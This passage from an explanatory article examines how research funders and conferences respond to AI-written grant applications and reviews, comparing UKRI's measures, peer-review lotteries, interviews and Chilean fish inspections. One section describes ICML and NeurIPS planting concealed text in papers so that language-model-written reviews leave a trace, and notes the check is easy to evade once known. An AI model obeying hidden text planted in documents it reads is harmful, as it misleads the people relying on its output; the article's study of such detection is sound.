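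A lottery gives people a reason to enter more than once, especially if AI can write each entry in seconds. A funder that uses one would need to limit entries per person and check that each entrant exists.

### UKRI's eight measures

In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, partly in response to AI. It cites completed trials for only one of them.

| Measure | Evidence or status |
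|---|---|
| Limits on applications to busy calls | Already in use, no trial cited |
| Larger and longer awards for strategic priorities | No trial cited |
| More freedom for program directors to choose how to assess proposals | No trial cited |
| Interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards | No trial cited |
| Review by fellow applicants | Trials by two research councils |
| Staff rejecting applications at the start | Being tested |
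| Weighting several criteria to suit each call | Being tested |
| AI-assisted assessment | Planned test on past applications |

Larger awards mean fewer competitions, but Salmon points out that they also raise the stakes in each one. Applicants then have more to gain from gaming the process. The AI test will compare the software's conclusions with UKRI's past decisions, so it won't show what applicants do once they know AI is judging them.

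In distributed peer review, applicants review each other's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Applying also takes more work, because everyone who submits a proposal has to read several others. In a German trial that compared the method with an ordinary panel in the same funding round, each reviewer spent about 60% less time on reviews, according to the Volkswagen Foundation. The total time saved was smaller because more people took part. The foundation also found that decisions came much faster, but concluded that the method probably wouldn't replace panels completely.

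Applicants who review each other have a reason to mark their rivals down, but with hundreds of competitors, getting one proposal rejected barely improves an applicant's own chance. The temptation to score unfairly is greater in a small call, or if two applicants can agree to help each other. Applicants may also have AI write their reviews, as some of the reviewers described below did.

### Interviews and shorter forms

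In an interview, an applicant has to explain the project without a language model's help, or with little time to use one. An Australian health research center tried short proposals followed by interviews in 2012 and 2013. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants spent about seven days on each proposal, and decisions took six to eight weeks. The center interviewed 40 applicants and funded 21 of them, so the interviews evidently affected who got funded.

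But that was long before ChatGPT, and the center had already chosen whom to interview largely from their written proposals. An applicant whose honest but plain proposal doesn't make the shortlist never gets to explain it. Interviewing everyone would also take too much time, which is probably why UKRI intends to use interviews only for higher-risk awards.

Liu and colleagues cite an Australian study in which shortening a grant form didn't reduce the time people spent on it. A survey in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* may explain why. Applicants spent 30% of their time on the main argument for the project and another 28% on background reading, early analysis and research design, but only 4% on letters of support. Removing attachments, as UKRI is doing, leaves most of this work in place. That may be for the best, since applicants need to do some of it to come up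 with a good project.

### A concealed check at ICML

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, asks many of its authors to review other people's papers. In 2026, it had one reviewing policy that banned language models and another that allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their writing. Reviewers who strongly preferred the second policy did not have to follow the first.

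The organizers then checked whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had complied. Without telling reviewers beforehand, they marked each paper in a way that would usually leave a trace in a review if AI had written it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 people contained such a trace, about 1% of all reviews. Of those people, 398 were reviewing in exchange for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected all 497 papers linked to them. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

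Because a false accusation could have led to someone losing a publication, the organizers gave each paper its own randomly chosen trace instead of using software that infers AI use from writing style. The chance of picking any one trace was less than one in ten billion. The organizers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review, among all those covered by the ban, at 0.0001. A person also checked every flag, in case a reviewer had noticed the trace and was only commenting on it. An honest reviewer who happens to write like a language model was therefore much less likely to be wrongly accused than an honest applicant facing a suspicious admissions officer.

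The penalty was harsher on some people than others. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by an author who neglects their reviewing duties or breaks the AI policy, including papers with co-authors who did nothing wrong. The organizers stressed that they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

NeurIPS, another large conference, used a similar check later that year, and several reviewers noticed it. One of them, the computer scientist Sören Auer, wrote in a post quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026): "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." He had first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew the objection when he found the same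 thing in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have realized their mistake. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize the papers.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless AI reviews. Both sides may be right. The check is meant to protect authors, who benefit when reviewers read their papers, but it harms an innocent author if it leads a reviewer to suspect them.

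Such a check may also catch fewer people each time it is used. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check isn't hard to get around once people know about it, and that word got out early in the review period. It still caught hundreds of reviewers, probably the least careful ones. If a later conference catches fewer, its organizers won't know whether reviewers have stopped using AI or started hiding it. The NeurIPS organizers refused to discuss their method in detail because revealing the details would make it less effective.

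### Fish inspections in Chile

An inspector can also announce the rule and keep only the timing of visits secret. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished fish, every September while it breeds. In 2015, the national fish service let researchers randomly decide which groups of market vendors its inspectors would visit, how often, and whether on a fixed or an unpredictable schedule. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings for a typical vendor.

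Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, sent people posing as ordinary shoppers on about 900 visits across 106 groups of vendors to try to buy hake. The table shows how much inspections changed the share of stalls selling hake, whether displayed or hidden, compared with markets with neither inspections nor an information campaign.

| Type of inspection | Change in share of stalls selling hake |
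|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | −6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 percentage points |
| Twice a week | −7 percentage points |
| Once a week | −16 percentage points |

The effect of the fixed schedule was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two schedules would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.036), but the evidence for a gap between one visit and two was weaker (p = 0.28).

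Vendors moved between markets during the week, so if inspectors always came to the Monday market, a vendor could stop selling hake there and sell it somewhere else on Thursday. The vendors' behavior fitted this pattern, but the fish service chose which market to visit partly for practical reasons, so this part of the evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

They also learned how to avoid fines during an inspection. Some hid the fish. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, which inspectors tended to accept. Many admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks, compared with none in markets far from any inspections.

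This helps explain why more visits may have worked less well. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model a vendor's expected gain from selling hidden hake as

v − Ωθ(1 − g) − c,

where v is the profit from selling, Ω the fine, θ the chance of an inspection that the vendor expects, g the chance that hiding works, and c the cost of hiding. Suppose the profit is $20, the fine $200 and the chance of an inspection 20%. Selling openly then loses $20 on average. If hiding costs $5 and works 70% of the time, the vendor gains $3. Each visit makes vendors expect more inspections, which discourages them, but it also teaches them what inspectors overlook.

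In the model, frequent visits work better once vendors have nothing more to learn. The experiment lasted only a month, so it couldn't test this. Unpredictable visits also cost more because inspectors have to be available at more times.

In some areas, the researchers also tried telling shoppers about the ban through letters, flyers and posters. This cut hake sales by about 13 points, though the estimate was less certain when it included hidden and frozen fish. Where there was only a campaign, they found no vendors hiding or freezing hake, since there was no inspector to fool. The fish service later expanded the campaign and changed its inspections, according to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*.

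A funder could choose a few proposals at random and check their claims thoroughly, for instance by asking for the data behind a preliminary result. Applicants could know about these checks without knowing whether they would face one. As in Chile, though, they might learn which claims the checkers tend to accept.

### Which rules have faced people who adapt

Unpredictable inspection has the strongest evidence, because a randomized experiment compared it with inspection on a fixed schedule while fish vendors were looking for ways to evade both. But no funder seems to have run a similar experiment with applicants.

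Funders have used lotteries with real applicants for years, and the British results suggest that lotteries lead to more applications. Nobody knows yet whether they reduce gaming near the cutoff for entering the pool. The NIH cap has also been used with real applicants, but its effect is hard to estimate without a comparison group. ICML's check caught reviewers who could have learned about it beforehand, but nobody knows how many avoided it.

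The case for the other rules rests mostly on reasoning. A longer ban should discourage weak proposals, a smoother lottery should make small gains in score less valuable, and an interview should expose someone who doesn't understand their own project. To test the last claim, UKRI could interview a random sample of applicants in an ordinary funding call, compare the results with their written scores, and repeat this over several years as applicants learn to prepare.
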